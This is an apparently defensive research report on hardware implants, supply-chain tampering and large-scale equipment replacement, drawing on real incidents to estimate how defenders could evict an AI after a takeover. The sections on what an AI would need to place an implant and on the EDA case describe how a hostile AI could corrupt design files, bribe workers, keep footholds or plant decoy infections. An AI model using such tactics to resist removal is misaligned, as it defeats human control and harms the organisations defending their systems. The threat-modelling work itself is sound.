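Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021 with a broader story. Robertson and Riley (2021), in *The Long Hack*, describe three incidents:

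- In 2010 the US Department of Defense found thousands of its servers sending military network data to China, because of code hidden in the chips that start the machine.
- In 2014 Intel discovered that a Chinese hacking group had entered its network through a server that downloaded malware from a supplier's update site.
- In 2015 the FBI warned several companies that Chinese operatives had concealed an extra chip containing a backdoor in one manufacturer's servers.

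Only the 2015 incident involves added hardware. The Pentagon case, as described, involves altered boot firmware, which defenders could remove by reflashing. The Intel case involves a corrupted software update. Retellings have confused these kinds of tampering. The trade publication DCD, for example, attributed the Pentagon incident to "secret chips".

Bloomberg's sourcing was better than in 2018. Schneier (2021), in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, quotes its statement that 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials knew of the government's long scrutiny of Supermicro's products. That scrutiny included an FBI investigation, begun around 2012, in which agents monitored a small group of Supermicro workers. Mike Quinn, a former executive at Cisco and Microsoft, also said on the record that US Air Force officials had briefed him about added chips on Supermicro boards,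 according to Vumetric's *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (2021). His evidence is still second-hand, since he was reporting what the officials told him.

Bloomberg said the authorities had long kept the matter quiet while they studied the attack and built defences. This could explain why officials published nothing, but it also makes the claim harder to test. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, was unconvinced. Government agencies declined to comment, and DCD noted that outsiders did not know whether the FBI was still investigating.

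Nobody has publicly produced an altered board, a photograph of one or a laboratory report. The charges US prosecutors brought against three former Supermicro employees in 2026 are unrelated to hidden chips. PC Gamer's *Supermicro 'committed to protecting America’s advanced technologies and intellectual property'* reports that the case concerns smuggling AI servers to China.

### Three claims of different strength

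People who argue about the Supermicro story often switch between three claims. The first is that someone could build such an implant, which researchers have shown is possible. In December 2018, Trammell Hudson demonstrated a proof of concept for a Supermicro board at a hacker conference in Germany. The following year, Monta Elkins added a small chip to a Cisco firewall using equipment that cost about $200. Each worked on a device he had in hand, which is far easier than getting thousands of altered boards through a factory. TidBITS's *Apple Categorically Denies Businessweek’s China Hack Report* says that the publication's contacts with manufacturing experience were extremely doubtful that anyone could have done it as described without being noticed.

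The second claim is that states tamper with equipment on its way to customers, a practice called interdiction. The evidence for this is good. Bloomberg noted in its 2018 article that US spy agencies favour interdiction, according to documents that the former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor Edward Snowden leaked. In one, a 2010 internal report that the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, the NSA describes intercepting shipments of network equipment, installing implants and sending the packages on. These operations targeted particular customers, so they aren't evidence that anyone has altered a whole production run.

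The third claim, that the Supermicro events took place, remains unproven. In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, Schneier (2018) thought the attack was plausible but didn't believe it had happened, because someone would have published a photograph if spies had altered motherboards in bulk, and because easier and less obvious backdoors were available. By 2021 he was recounting the follow-up's claims as fact, but his argument about the missing photograph has grown stronger since. Companies resell and scrap old servers, so if spies altered thousands of boards, some should have reached people with no reason to keep quiet. US officials may well have investigated Supermicro, and a small operation against a few customers could have left no public trace. The larger operation described in the 2018 article is hard to believe because no altered board has been made public.

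### Undocumented radios in solar inverters

A similar dispute began in May 2025 over inverters, which convert power from solar panels and batteries into the form the grid uses. Reuters reported that US experts who take equipment apart for security checks had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters. They had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Utilities usually put firewalls between inverters and their makers, but a hidden radio could bypass these firewalls.

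The report, carried by TechCentral, relied on two anonymous sources who would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices they had found. China's embassy in Washington objected to the "distorting and smearing" of the country's infrastructure achievements. Huawei, the largest inverter maker, declined to comment. The US Department of Energy said manufacturers often failed to document what their products could do, perhaps without malicious intent. Schneier (2025) called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*.

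Unlike the Supermicro dispute, this one led to an official inspection whose results became known. The Department of Energy examined about 30 inverters and, in a report dated 20 January 2026, said it had found no definitive evidence of malicious wireless functions. Two inverters differed from their documents, but inspectors judged the differences unintentional. The likely reason, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026), is that documents often list only the communication features the maker has switched on. Groom reported for Reuters that the department shared its analysis with some companies in the industry but did not publish it.

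A sample of 30 inverters is enough to cast doubt on the idea that hidden radios are common, but not to rule out rare ones. If 1% of inverters had a malicious radio, a random sample of 30 would include none of them 74% of the time (0.99^30). The sample is more informative if a factory puts the radio in every unit of a model, because checking one unit would then be enough to check the model. The findings also don't settle the claim about batteries.

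A radio would matter because an attacker could use inverters to cause one decisive disruption. Experts told Reuters that control of 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption to Europe's electricity supplies. Chinese-made inverters serve more than 200 gigawatts of solar capacity there, so an attacker would need about 2% of it. But the German broadcaster DW reports no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

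An attacker may not need a hidden radio, because many inverters already have an official internet connection. pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026) reports that the security company Jakkaru found a software flaw in small inverters from the Chinese maker AP Systems that would have let an attacker shut down about 100,000 of them at once. Jakkaru's managing director estimated that AI had cut the work from three days to an hour. At roughly 800 watts each, these inverters total 80 megawatts, far short of 3 gigawatts. AP Systems fixed the flaw with a patch, but a patch could not fix an unwanted radio.

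In July 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), acted on the official connections by barring new models of foreign-made inverters from the approval they need for sale. It cited dependence on foreign suppliers and the risk that foreign firms or hackers could use inverters' remote connections, so the ban isn't evidence that anyone found hidden hardware. In August the FCC clarified that the ban included wired connections, and exempted inverters that don't feed the grid.

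### What an AI would need to place one

A hardware implant has to enter a machine during design, manufacture or shipping. An AI that has seized computers through hacking cannot physically handle hardware at any of these stages, so it would have to corrupt the design files or get people to help.

Circuit boards are built from design files, which an AI that broke into a manufacturer could alter. Factory workers might then unknowingly build the altered board. Someone would still have to supply any extra part, and the board would have to pass the engineers' reviews and tests. The task would be much easier if people had already given AI systems the design work, as they do in AI 2027.

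Recruiting people avoids some of these obstacles. An AI could bribe a factory worker or pay a courier who doesn't know who the client is. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, already uses bribery to expand. But each recruit can confess, and a courier can divert only a few packages at a time.

The AI would also have to start early, because a corrupted design affects only machines built afterwards. If a data centre replaces a fifth of its servers each year, a full year of altered production would reach at most a fifth of them. A fast-growing AI company would be more exposed, because a larger share of its servers would be new. Even then, the implant would probably give the AI only a way back into the server, as one in a BMC would.

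An AI with administrator access can try to alter firmware immediately, without a factory or an accomplice. It would have reason to attempt a hardware implant only if it expected defenders to reflash all firmware and had months to prepare.

### Finding and removing altered hardware

| Where the attacker acts | Machines affected | How defenders could expose it | What replacement machines must avoid |
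|---|---|---|---|
| Design files | Every machine built from the altered design | Compare a board with an older design kept offline | The altered design, whichever factory uses it |
| Factory | Anything from a few boards to a whole production run | Compare a board with the true design, using X-rays where parts are hidden | The same factory or parts supplier |
| Shipping | Selected deliveries | Compare the delivered machine with one collected at the factory | The same delivery route |

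Factories often check finished boards automatically against the design files. If an AI had altered those files, boards with the alteration would pass the check and clean ones might fail. To detect the change, defenders would need a copy of the design from before the intrusion, or engineers who could explain what every part was for.

Tampering is easier to discover when it affects more machines. If a corrupted design affected all 10,000 servers in a data centre, a careful inspection of one could reveal it, and technicians could then check the same place on the others. If an attacker had intercepted and altered only five of the servers, inspecting 500 at random would find at least one of the five about 23% of the time. Interdiction is therefore harder to discover, but it would let an AI keep control of far fewer machines.

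Inspection can also fail when the supplier chooses what inspectors see. In the 2026 smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the defendants used thousands of non-working replicas to stand in for servers they had sent to China. Buyers looking for implants should pick machines at random and test them while they run. Network monitoring could also detect an implant's traffic to its controller. In Bloomberg's disputed account, odd traffic helped lead Apple to the chips.

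Defenders can discard an altered board once they find it, but switching suppliers helps only if the new one doesn't share the source of the problem. American-assembled inverters still get nearly all their chips and power components from other countries, according to a Department of Energy assessment cited in flyingpenguin's blog post *FCC Declares War on “Foreign” Robots and Power Inverters*. Foreign makers can win an exemption from the FCC's ban on foreign inverters by disclosing their supply chains and committing to manufacture in the United States, without any audit of their code or firmware, according to the law firm Stoel Rives' *It Happened* (2026). The ban also leaves installed inverters in service, so it wouldn't remove an implant already in them.

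## Cases in which defenders replaced the hardware

Defenders rarely replace hardware on a large scale to remove an intruder. The best documented case is the response to a 2023 espionage campaign against email gateways made by the American company Barracuda Networks.

### Barracuda's email gateways

Barracuda's Email Security Gateway checks an organisation's incoming and outgoing mail. Customers run it as a physical appliance or a virtual one, meaning software that behaves like a separate computer. On 18 May 2023 Barracuda learned of odd traffic from some appliances and hired Mandiant, an incident-response company owned by Google. The next day Barracuda found the cause, a flaw in the software that screens attachments. Attackers only had to email an attachment to the organisation, and the appliance ran their commands when it scanned the file.

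In its first report, *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor* (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023), Mandiant attributed the campaign to a group it calls UNC4841 and concluded with high confidence that the group was spying for China. The group had been using the flaw since October 2022. Almost a third of the affected organisations were government agencies.

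Barracuda sent every appliance a patch for the flaw on 20 May and a second patch, meant to contain the intrusion, on 21 May. By 22 May, UNC4841 had begun altering its malware so that the clean-up would no longer work, and over the next two days it was active on victims' appliances in at least 16 countries. John Bambenek of the security company Netenrich said in The Record's *Barracuda tells customers to rip out vulnerable hardware* that this was possible partly because Barracuda had to send the same clean-up script to all its customers, who discussed it openly online, and the attackers were paying attention.

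On 31 May Barracuda advised customers with compromised appliances to replace them. On 6 June it repeated the advice more urgently, telling them to replace the appliances "regardless of patch version level" (KrebsOnSecurity, 2023). The replacements were free.

About 5% of active appliances showed signs of compromise. Barracuda did not give the number, but the security company Rapid7 counted roughly 11,000 vulnerable appliances on the internet. If about that many were active in total, UNC4841 had compromised around 550.

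### Why Barracuda did not just clean them

Outside experts assumed that the attackers had reached the firmware. Caitlin Condon of Rapid7 told customers that the change of advice implied malware that could survive a wipe. Nicholas Weaver of the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley thought the attackers had probably corrupted the firmware.

The malware that Larsen and colleagues describe sat in the appliance's ordinary software, as fake Barracuda modules, altered startup scripts and a rootkit in the operating system. CISA found another backdoor, which it named Submarine, in a database on the appliance. Wiping the whole disk and reinstalling from a trusted copy would have removed all of these, so the published evidence doesn't show that the hardware had to be replaced.

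Mandiant's Austin Larsen gave a different reason in TechTarget's *Chinese nation-state actor behind Barracuda ESG attacks*. He said Barracuda chose not to reimage the appliances from their recovery partition because the attackers were sophisticated and it lacked "full visibility into all compromised appliances". A recovery partition is a section of the appliance's disk that holds a spare copy of its software. An intruder with full control of the appliance might be able to alter that copy too, so it is a poor source for a reimage. NIST's guidance says replacement may be necessary in a situation like Barracuda's.

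Customers with virtual appliances didn't have to replace any hardware. They could delete the old appliance and set up a new one, which is closer to reimaging. Bambenek expected replacement to be harder for customers who had to wait for a new physical appliance.

The FBI's *Suspected PRC Cyber Actors Continue to Globally Exploit Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2023), a warning issued on 23 August, called Barracuda's patches "ineffective", reported that intrusions were continuing and told customers to remove all ESG appliances immediately. But Barracuda's head of security, Riaz Lakhani, told Cybersecurity Dive that the first patch had completely fixed the flaw.

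Much of the disagreement disappears if the patch kept new intruders out but did not remove those already inside. According to Duo's *Researchers Detail New Backdoors Used in Barracuda ESG Attacks*, all the malicious activity Mandiant saw after the patch was on appliances UNC4841 had already compromised. But the FBI considered the affected appliances still vulnerable to the original attack, although its warning gives no example of attackers breaking into an appliance after it was patched.

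### What UNC4841 kept

UNC4841 had prepared for the replacements. On 30 May, the day before Barracuda first published its advice to replace appliances, Mandiant saw the group using Submarine, a backdoor that Mandiant calls DepthCharge. According to an Ars Technica story reposted by technology24foryou (2023), the group used it to infect new appliances. The backdoor was in the database, so a customer who restored a backup of the old appliance onto the new one could copy the backdoor too.

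The group used DepthCharge selectively. TechTarget's *Mandiant reveals new backdoors used in Barracuda ESG attacks* reports that it was on about 2.64% of the compromised appliances, or roughly 15 if the estimate of 550 is right. The targets included US and foreign government bodies. Neither TechTarget nor Ars Technica reports how many replacement appliances DepthCharge reinfected, so DepthCharge is better evidence of the group's planning than of its success.

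UNC4841 also had ways to keep access without the appliance. Some stored emails contained plain-text passwords, which the group used to log in to people's mailboxes, in several cases on the first attempt. Mandiant thought the group wanted to keep reading the mail after the clean-up.

In some networks UNC4841 tried to get beyond the email gateway. Larsen and colleagues describe one where it scanned more than 50 sections over nine days. SecurityWeek's *Chinese APT Was Prepared for Remediation Efforts in Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Attack* reports that the group also tried to reach central login systems and remote-access equipment. UNC4841 also got into a server that distributes Windows updates inside an organisation. That server could have been a much better foothold than an email gateway, because other computers install what it sends them.

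Barracuda (2023) told customers that it had investigated only its own product and that they should review the rest of their networks. CISA's *Barracuda Networks Releases Update to Address ESG Vulnerability* (2023) also urged them to hunt for signs of the intruders. The FBI advised them to change every password and certificate that had been on the appliance. It warned that scanning the appliance might find nothing because the attackers had hidden their traces, and it advised customers to search their network logs as well.

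Barracuda marked the incident as resolved for most customers on 3 August, 75 days after the first patch. At the end of that month, Mandiant still considered a limited number of victims at risk.

UNC4841 prepared a way back into only its most valuable targets. An AI that expected a worldwide clean-up might prepare one for every target, but it would still have to move from an email gateway to more useful machines before defenders noticed it.

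### Cisco's firewalls

In September 2025 Cisco disclosed that spies had broken into some of its ASA firewalls, which control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. On some older ASA 5500-X models, the spies had altered the small program that starts the device, so their implant could survive a restart and a software upgrade. Cisco linked the attackers to ArcaneDoor, an espionage campaign from the previous year.

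The altered models had no secure boot, so nothing checked the startup program before it ran. Cisco said it had found no such alteration on newer models that had this protection. This is some of the best evidence from real attacks that secure boot makes it harder for attackers to keep control of a device, although the attackers may have started with the easiest models.

CISA issued Emergency Directive 25-03 on 25 September. It gave US civilian agencies until the end of the next day to copy the memory of their internet-facing ASA firewalls, send it to CISA for analysis, and install Cisco's fixes on supported models. Agencies had until 30 September to permanently disconnect any model whose support was ending by that date. An agency that found signs of compromise had to take the firewall off the network but leave it switched on to preserve the evidence in its memory.

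A CISA official said the agencies had hundreds of ASA firewalls. The directive covered all of them, so that figure is little help in estimating how many the spies had broken into.

Defenders could have cleaned the older firewalls by installing Cisco's repaired software, which checked the startup program and removed the attackers' change if it found one. But a cleaned firewall would still have lacked secure boot, and Cisco would soon stop fixing flaws in these models, so CISA's order to disconnect them made sense even for firewalls that no one had attacked.

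In November 2025, CISA reported that some agencies had marked firewalls as patched after installing software versions that were still vulnerable.

In April 2026, CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described Firestarter, a backdoor found on a Cisco Firepower firewall that a US civilian agency had patched and kept. The attackers had installed it before the agency applied the September 2025 patches. It survived them, and the attackers used it to regain access in March 2026. Replacing the firewall in September would have removed the backdoor, but the agency had no obvious reason to do so, since Cisco still supported the model and the directive required only a patch.

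### Aramco, Viasat and Maersk

Attackers who want to destroy data usually reveal themselves, so their victims have less need to search for hidden implants and can concentrate on getting machines working again.

On 15 August 2012, malware called Shamoon wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Oil production continued because it ran on separate systems, but office work stopped or moved to paper. Chris Kubecka, a security consultant who worked for the company afterwards, told CNN in 2015 that Aramco had sent staff to factories in South-East Asia to buy 50,000 hard disks. She said the purchase was large enough to strain the world's supply.

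Shamoon overwrote the data on the disks but did not break them, so Aramco could probably have reused most of them. New disks let technicians start rebuilding straight away and keep the old ones as evidence. The company said it had restored its main internal services within 11 days, while Kubecka said full recovery took five months. Both can be true, because the five months included building a more secure network. Shamoon reappeared in 2016 at other Saudi organisations, but no public evidence suggests that the attackers used a foothold left from 2012.

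Viasat had to replace customers' modems mainly because it couldn't repair them remotely. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers entered the management network of the company's KA-SAT satellite service. They sent commands that overwrote data in the flash memory of tens of thousands of customers' modems. The modems could no longer connect to the network, so Viasat couldn't send them a repair.

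Viasat said that March that the attack had not damaged the modems' electronics, and that a factory reset could make a modem usable again. But the modems were in homes and businesses across Europe, and posting a new one was often quicker than collecting, resetting and returning the old one. By the end of the month Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems to its distributors. It told Reuters that the attackers were still trying to disrupt the network. The new modems gave no protection against these attempts, since the original attack had come through Viasat's own management systems.

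The attack also cut the remote connections of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, though the turbines kept generating power. Repairs took more than a month. An AI that wanted only a single disruption could cause a similar delay without leaving an implant in any modem.

The shipping company Maersk recovered faster than Viasat from an attack on more machines, and did so without replacing hardware on a large scale. In June 2017, the destructive malware NotPetya spread through Maersk's network after arriving in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Jim Hagemann Snabe, then Maersk's chairman, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, or about 4,900 machines a day.

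It could do so because NotPetya attacked the contents of disks and not the firmware. Reflashing the same 49,000 machines by hand, at the half-hour per machine assumed earlier, would have taken 50 technicians about 12 weeks.

Maersk's recovery also depended on luck. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that NotPetya had wiped nearly all of the roughly 150 domain controllers that managed the company's accounts and served as backups for one another. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the malware arrived, and staff carried its data to Britain to rebuild the rest. Without that copy, new computers would have been little help, because Maersk would have had to recreate its accounts and permissions from scratch.

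### The Economic Development Administration

The US Economic Development Administration (EDA), a small agency in the Department of Commerce, destroyed equipment in response to a malware infection that was much smaller than it believed. In December 2011 the department's incident-response team warned the EDA about possible malware. The team had misread the network records, and its first notice listed 146 of the agency's machines and other components when it should have listed two. The team sent a corrected notice the next day, but the wording was unclear, and the EDA still believed the infection was widespread.

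In January 2012 the agency cut itself off from the department's network, which left its staff without their usual email and internet services. It hired a security contractor, which first found signs of highly persistent malware, but these turned out to be false alarms. The contractor then found only common malware that ordinary cleaning could remove. But the agency's head of information technology feared an attack by a foreign state and wanted a guarantee that nothing had survived, which the contractor couldn't give.

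The agency therefore began destroying its equipment, including printers, cameras, keyboards and mice. According to a 2013 report by the department's inspector general, the agency had destroyed equipment worth about $170,000 by August 2012 and stopped only because it ran out of money for the work. It had planned to destroy another $3 million worth. The whole response cost more than $2.7 million, mostly for contractors and temporary systems. That was over half of the agency's annual technology budget. Another agency that received a warning at the same time fixed its machines within weeks.

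The EDA had asked for proof that no malware remained, which no scan can provide. Once it insisted on certainty, each clean result seemed only to show that the malware was well hidden. An AI could try to exploit this by leaving a few conspicuous signs of infection on equipment it had never taken over. If defenders then scrapped that equipment, they would add to the disruption.

### How the cases compare

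| Case | What the attackers changed | Why the owners replaced or rebuilt | Scale | Time | Did the intruders return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barracuda, 2023 | Software on email gateways | The maker couldn't see everything the intruders had done | Perhaps 550 appliances | 75 days until resolved for most customers | They kept access to some mailboxes |
| Cisco ASA, 2025 | Startup program of old firewalls | The models lacked secure boot and were losing support | Unknown number of old models, among hundreds of ASA firewalls at US agencies | Five days to disconnect them | Yes, through a patched firewall that its owner had kept |
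| Saudi Aramco, 2012 | Data on disks | New disks were probably faster to use | 50,000 disks, by one account | 11 days for main services, five months in full | No public sign of it |
| Viasat, 2022 | Data in modems' flash memory | The company couldn't repair offline modems remotely | Nearly 30,000 new modems | More than a month | They kept attacking the network |
| Maersk, 2017 | Data on disks | It reinstalled and mostly kept its hardware | 49,000 servers and PCs | Ten days | No public sign of it |
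| EDA, 2012–13 | Ordinary malware on a few machines | Nobody could prove the rest were clean | Equipment worth about $170,000 | About a year | No skilled intruder was ever found |

None of these intruders is known to have got back in through a device its owner had thrown away. UNC4841 kept its access through passwords, and the attackers in the Firestarter case used a firewall that was still in service. No attacker is known to have returned to Aramco or Maersk, but this is weaker evidence, because companies rarely publicise a second intrusion and attackers who had already destroyed the data may have had no reason to come back.

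A decision to replace hardware is poor evidence that an implant could not be removed. Cisco had a way to clean its old firewalls, and a reset could have revived Viasat's modems. Barracuda and the EDA both acted because they doubted that machines were clean. Barracuda had good reason to doubt this because skilled attackers had just defeated its first clean-up, and it advised replacing only appliances with signs of compromise. The EDA had no such evidence and started destroying all its equipment.

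After an AI takeover, defenders, like Barracuda, would often face a capable intruder whose actions they could only partly reconstruct, so they might reasonably replace machines that a reimage would have cleaned. But Barracuda had to replace only about one in twenty of its active appliances, and the factories that supplied Aramco's disks were still running.

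## How long it takes to replace equipment across a whole sector

Replacing equipment takes much longer when a whole sector needs it at once. Suppose an AI had compromised the industrial controllers (small computers that operate equipment such as pumps and valves) at every water and power company in a country. The companies would all order replacements from the same few makers, and most would have to wait while the factories built them.

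### A simple estimate

The replacement time is roughly

T = L + (N − S)/P

L is the lead time for the first new unit, meaning the wait between ordering it and receiving it. N is the number of units the sector needs, S is the usable stock, and P is the number of new units that makers can divert to the sector each month.

The following numbers are only illustrative. If the country needs 100,000 controllers and has 10,000 in stock, makers must supply the other 90,000. If they can deliver 5,000 a month after a three-month wait, replacement takes 3 + 90,000/5,000, or 21 months. A single company that needed 1,000 controllers could take them from stock immediately. Even with no stock, it would wait only 3 + 1,000/5,000, or 3.2 months.

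Limited factory output causes most of the sector's wait. Removing the initial wait would save three months, while doubling output would save nine. If three other countries each needed as many controllers and the makers divided their output equally, P would fall to 1,250 and the replacement would take 75 months.

The estimate assumes that any controller in stock can replace any other and that technicians can install new ones as fast as they arrive. If technicians could install only 3,000 a month, the work would take about 33 months, even if factories supplied controllers faster than that.

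An AI loses the use of a controller as soon as someone disconnects it, so evicting the AI can take less time than T. If the owners can manage without their suspect controllers, they can disconnect them all on the first day, though the disruption may last until the new ones arrive. The AI may keep its access to some controllers for the full 21 months if the owners have to keep the old ones running.

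### Lead times in 2025 and 2026

Computer equipment was already scarce in 2026, mainly because AI data centres were buying so much of it. According to *Extended Component Lead Times Weigh on General Server Growth* (2026), by the market research firm TrendForce, manufacturers were giving AI servers priority, and the wait for processors and circuit boards for ordinary servers had grown to nearly a year. TrendForce's figures also cover the chips used in servers' management controllers (BMCs), which defenders might need after an attack on server firmware.

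Matt Kimball, an analyst quoted in Network World's *IT infrastructure shortages are real and lasting. Here’s how to cope* (2026), had heard of long delays from companies with 1,000 servers and companies with 10,000. A shortage of memory is the main cause, and it affects network switches as well as servers. SUPC, a purchasing body for British universities, explains that the largest cloud companies secure memory and storage years in advance, which leaves less for everyone else. The estimate for server memory in ITWeb's *Global memory shortage is stretching server lead times* (2026) comes from a distributor that sells memory, so it is weaker evidence. But the Irish government's Office of Government Procurement also warned, in *AI-Driven Memory Shortage* (2026), that the shortage was disrupting supplies of desktop and laptop computers.

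TechRadar's *AI server giants including HPE, Dell and more are reportedly hiking prices* reports that Dell expects the shortage to continue into 2027, and that the memory maker Micron has warned that supply will be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026.

Industrial controllers also need chips and circuit boards, so they could face some of the same delays. The three-month wait in the example is an assumption and could be too short.

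Large power transformers, which change the voltage of electricity on the grid, take much longer to obtain. In a survey for the International Energy Agency's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025), companies reported waits of up to four years, and average lead times had almost doubled since 2021. *Material and Equipment Unavailability*, from MRO, which oversees grid reliability in the American Midwest, reports longer waits, in some cases more than seven years for transformers and circuit breakers.

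| Equipment | Earlier wait | Recent wait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC chips | 11–16 weeks | 21–26 weeks | TrendForce |
| Power-management chips for ordinary servers | 21–26 weeks | 35–40 weeks expected | TrendForce |
| Companies' computing infrastructure | 30–45 days | 6, 12 or even 18 months | Network World |
| Server memory | 8–12 weeks | 20–40 weeks or more | ITWeb |
| Transformers at power stations | 143 weeks in 2024 | More than 160 weeks in early 2026 | ColoradoBiz |
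| Large substation transformers in the US | One to two years before 2020 | More than five years in 2024 | MRO |

These waits are for a buyer who joins the current queue. In an emergency, a government could move hospitals and water companies to the front, which would shorten their wait and lengthen everyone else's. If a whole sector needed priority, its members would still have to queue behind one another.

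### Compromised equipment and broken equipment

Malware can make a server, router or industrial controller untrustworthy without damaging it, and defenders can often reflash it instead of replacing it. A large power transformer is mostly steel, copper and oil, which can't hold malicious code. Malware could infect the electronic devices that monitor and protect the transformer, but defenders can replace those separately.

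Owners need to replace a transformer only if it is physically damaged. An intruder who opens circuit breakers can cut off a city's electricity, but engineers can close the breakers again if the equipment is intact. The long waits for new transformers would matter most if an AI wanted one decisive disruption and could cause physical damage on a large scale. They are poor evidence that an AI could keep control of a power grid.

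### The removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment

Since 2022, the United States has been carrying out a planned replacement of equipment from Huawei and ZTE across many networks, because the government considers the two Chinese companies a security risk. Under a 2019 law, the communications regulator, the FCC, reimburses mostly small phone and internet companies for removing the equipment.

Congress initially provided only $1.9 billion of the $4.98 billion in approved costs, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), so recipients were at first promised 39.5% of their costs. In December 2024, Congress authorised a loan for the remaining $3.08 billion, and most recipients got full funding in April 2025. The FCC has since repaid the loan from a sale of radio frequencies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion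 to Treasury*.

By 15 June 2026, almost four years after the FCC approved the applications, recipients had finished the work for 53 of the 126 applications in the main group, or 42%. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026) reports that 13 participants had started the final paperwork as of December, and the comparable figure for June was 22. The outlet's later story, *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026), compares the 13 with the 53 instead, which makes the work appear to have accelerated suddenly.

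There are fewer recipients than applications because some companies filed several. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), an order extending deadlines, lists 22 applications from Viaero and 12 from three other companies, so the main group has at most 96 recipients, including a university and a school district. Another company, Level 3, has until May 2027.

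Lack of money explains much of the delay, but more than half of the applications were still unfinished 14 months after full funding. About 35% of recipients that sent the latest updates reported trouble getting equipment, up from 17% six months earlier. Of the 26 companies that received extensions in May, half cited supply problems and seven cited permits.

Viaero told the FCC that a crew couldn't start work at a site until every piece of equipment was there, so one missing part could delay the whole site. Pine Telephone's supplier had lead times of 10 to 26 weeks for radios and other electronics, and some of Pine's orders took eight to ten months to arrive. Pine also received a router that didn't work with its network and had to wait for another. Union Telephone said that permits on federal and tribal land typically took 15 months, and in one case 51 months. In Alaska, Copper Valley Wireless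 had to move equipment by barge and then by helicopter when the weather allowed.

These companies had an incentive to blame others, because the FCC grants extensions only for delays that are not the company's fault. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Rejects Rip-And-Replace Extension Requests* (2026) reports that the FCC refused an extension to a school district that cited the global memory shortage but didn't explain how the shortage had delayed its work.

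The replacement could have gone faster in an emergency. Companies were able to keep their old equipment running while they waited for money, and a government facing an AI takeover could waive many of the permits. But the programme covered a small part of the industry, everyone knew which equipment had to go, and the makers of the new equipment were working normally. Defenders replacing controllers across several sectors might have none of these advantages.

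Several companies finished removing the old equipment long before they finished replacing it. Nemont Telephone had removed all of its Chinese equipment by February 2026 but didn't expect to complete its new network until November. Defenders could also evict an AI by removing the equipment it controls before replacements are ready, if people could tolerate the loss of service.

### Triage, repair and stockpiles

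The 21-month estimate assumes that defenders replace every controller, but they would probably try to replace fewer. The table shows several variations of the illustrative example.

| Change to the example | Calculation | Months |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 + 90,000/5,000 | 21 |
| Replace the 25,000 most important controllers first | 3 + 15,000/5,000 | 6 for those controllers |
| Reflash half and keep them | 3 + 40,000/5,000 | 11 |
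| Reflash half and find 15,000 refurbished ones | 3 + 25,000/5,000 | 8 |
| Double the makers' output | 3 + 90,000/10,000 | 12 |
| Factories close for six months and all the stock is suspect | 9 + 100,000/5,000 | 29 |
| Factories produce only a fifth as much | 3 + 90,000/1,000 | 93 |

Supplying the most important sites first helps them recover sooner, though it doesn't shorten the whole job. The 10,000 controllers in stock could go to hospitals' water supplies and large power stations in the first weeks, while less important sites ran by hand or shut down.

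Reflashing could remove much of the need for new equipment. Fifty technicians with clean firmware and a safe way to install it could reflash half the controllers before the first new ones arrived, if they worked at the rate estimated for Maersk's computers.

IT Brew's *How hardware got scarce in 2026* (2026) reports that during that year's shortage, buyers considered keeping machines for five to seven years and dealers refurbished discarded ones. After an AI takeover, a refurbished machine could carry an implant from its previous owner, as the altered firmware on IBM's rented servers showed, so defenders would have to reflash its firmware before using it. A company could also run its essential programs on fewer servers and leave the rest unplugged.

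If governments stopped the construction of AI data centres, which they might want to do anyway in such an emergency, manufacturers could divert more output to the defenders. The benefit wouldn't be immediate, because manufacturers have shifted production to types of memory that ordinary computers don't use.

Governments can also relax rules to let manufacturers use other parts. The FCC took only four days to let AT&T's suppliers substitute memory modules and one other kind of material in home routers because of shortages (*AT&T Services, Inc. Petition for Expedited Waiver*, 2026).

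A stockpile would help from the first day, and equipment stored since before the intrusion would be easier to trust. But to cut the replacement time in the example to six months with stock alone, the country would need 85,000 spare controllers, each the right model for its site. Old spares might also need security updates before anyone connected them.

Large transformers are even harder to stockpile. Pereira (2026), in *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, a presentation for the US Department of Energy, says makers build an average of about 1.3 large transformers to each design, so a spare for one site may not suit another. The largest weigh about 400 tons. Even the smaller transformers that serve neighbourhoods come in more than 80,000 configurations. People in government and industry told GAO, the US Congress's audit office, that a federal stockpile could make the shortage worse.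 MRO recommends that utilities share their spares and, where possible, hold more.

Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) found that grid equipment was still two to three years behind schedule in some markets. New factories may eventually shorten the wait. Power Magazine reports nearly $1.8 billion in planned expansions in North America.

The outlook would be much worse if the AI had also compromised the equipment makers. Their factories also depend on controllers and servers, which they would have to clean or replace before they could safely supply anyone else. Customers would have reason to distrust any equipment built since the intrusion, including spares they already had in storage. The first trustworthy controllers might then have to go to the factories that make controllers, because each month of restored production in the example would provide another 5,000.

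## Reinfection through software updates and suppliers

A clean disk or a new server still needs software, data and settings. The operating system comes from an installation image (a ready-made copy used to set up machines), programs and updates come from their makers, data comes from backups, and settings often come from a management tool. If an intruder has compromised any of these sources, defenders can put malicious code on a machine they have just cleaned.

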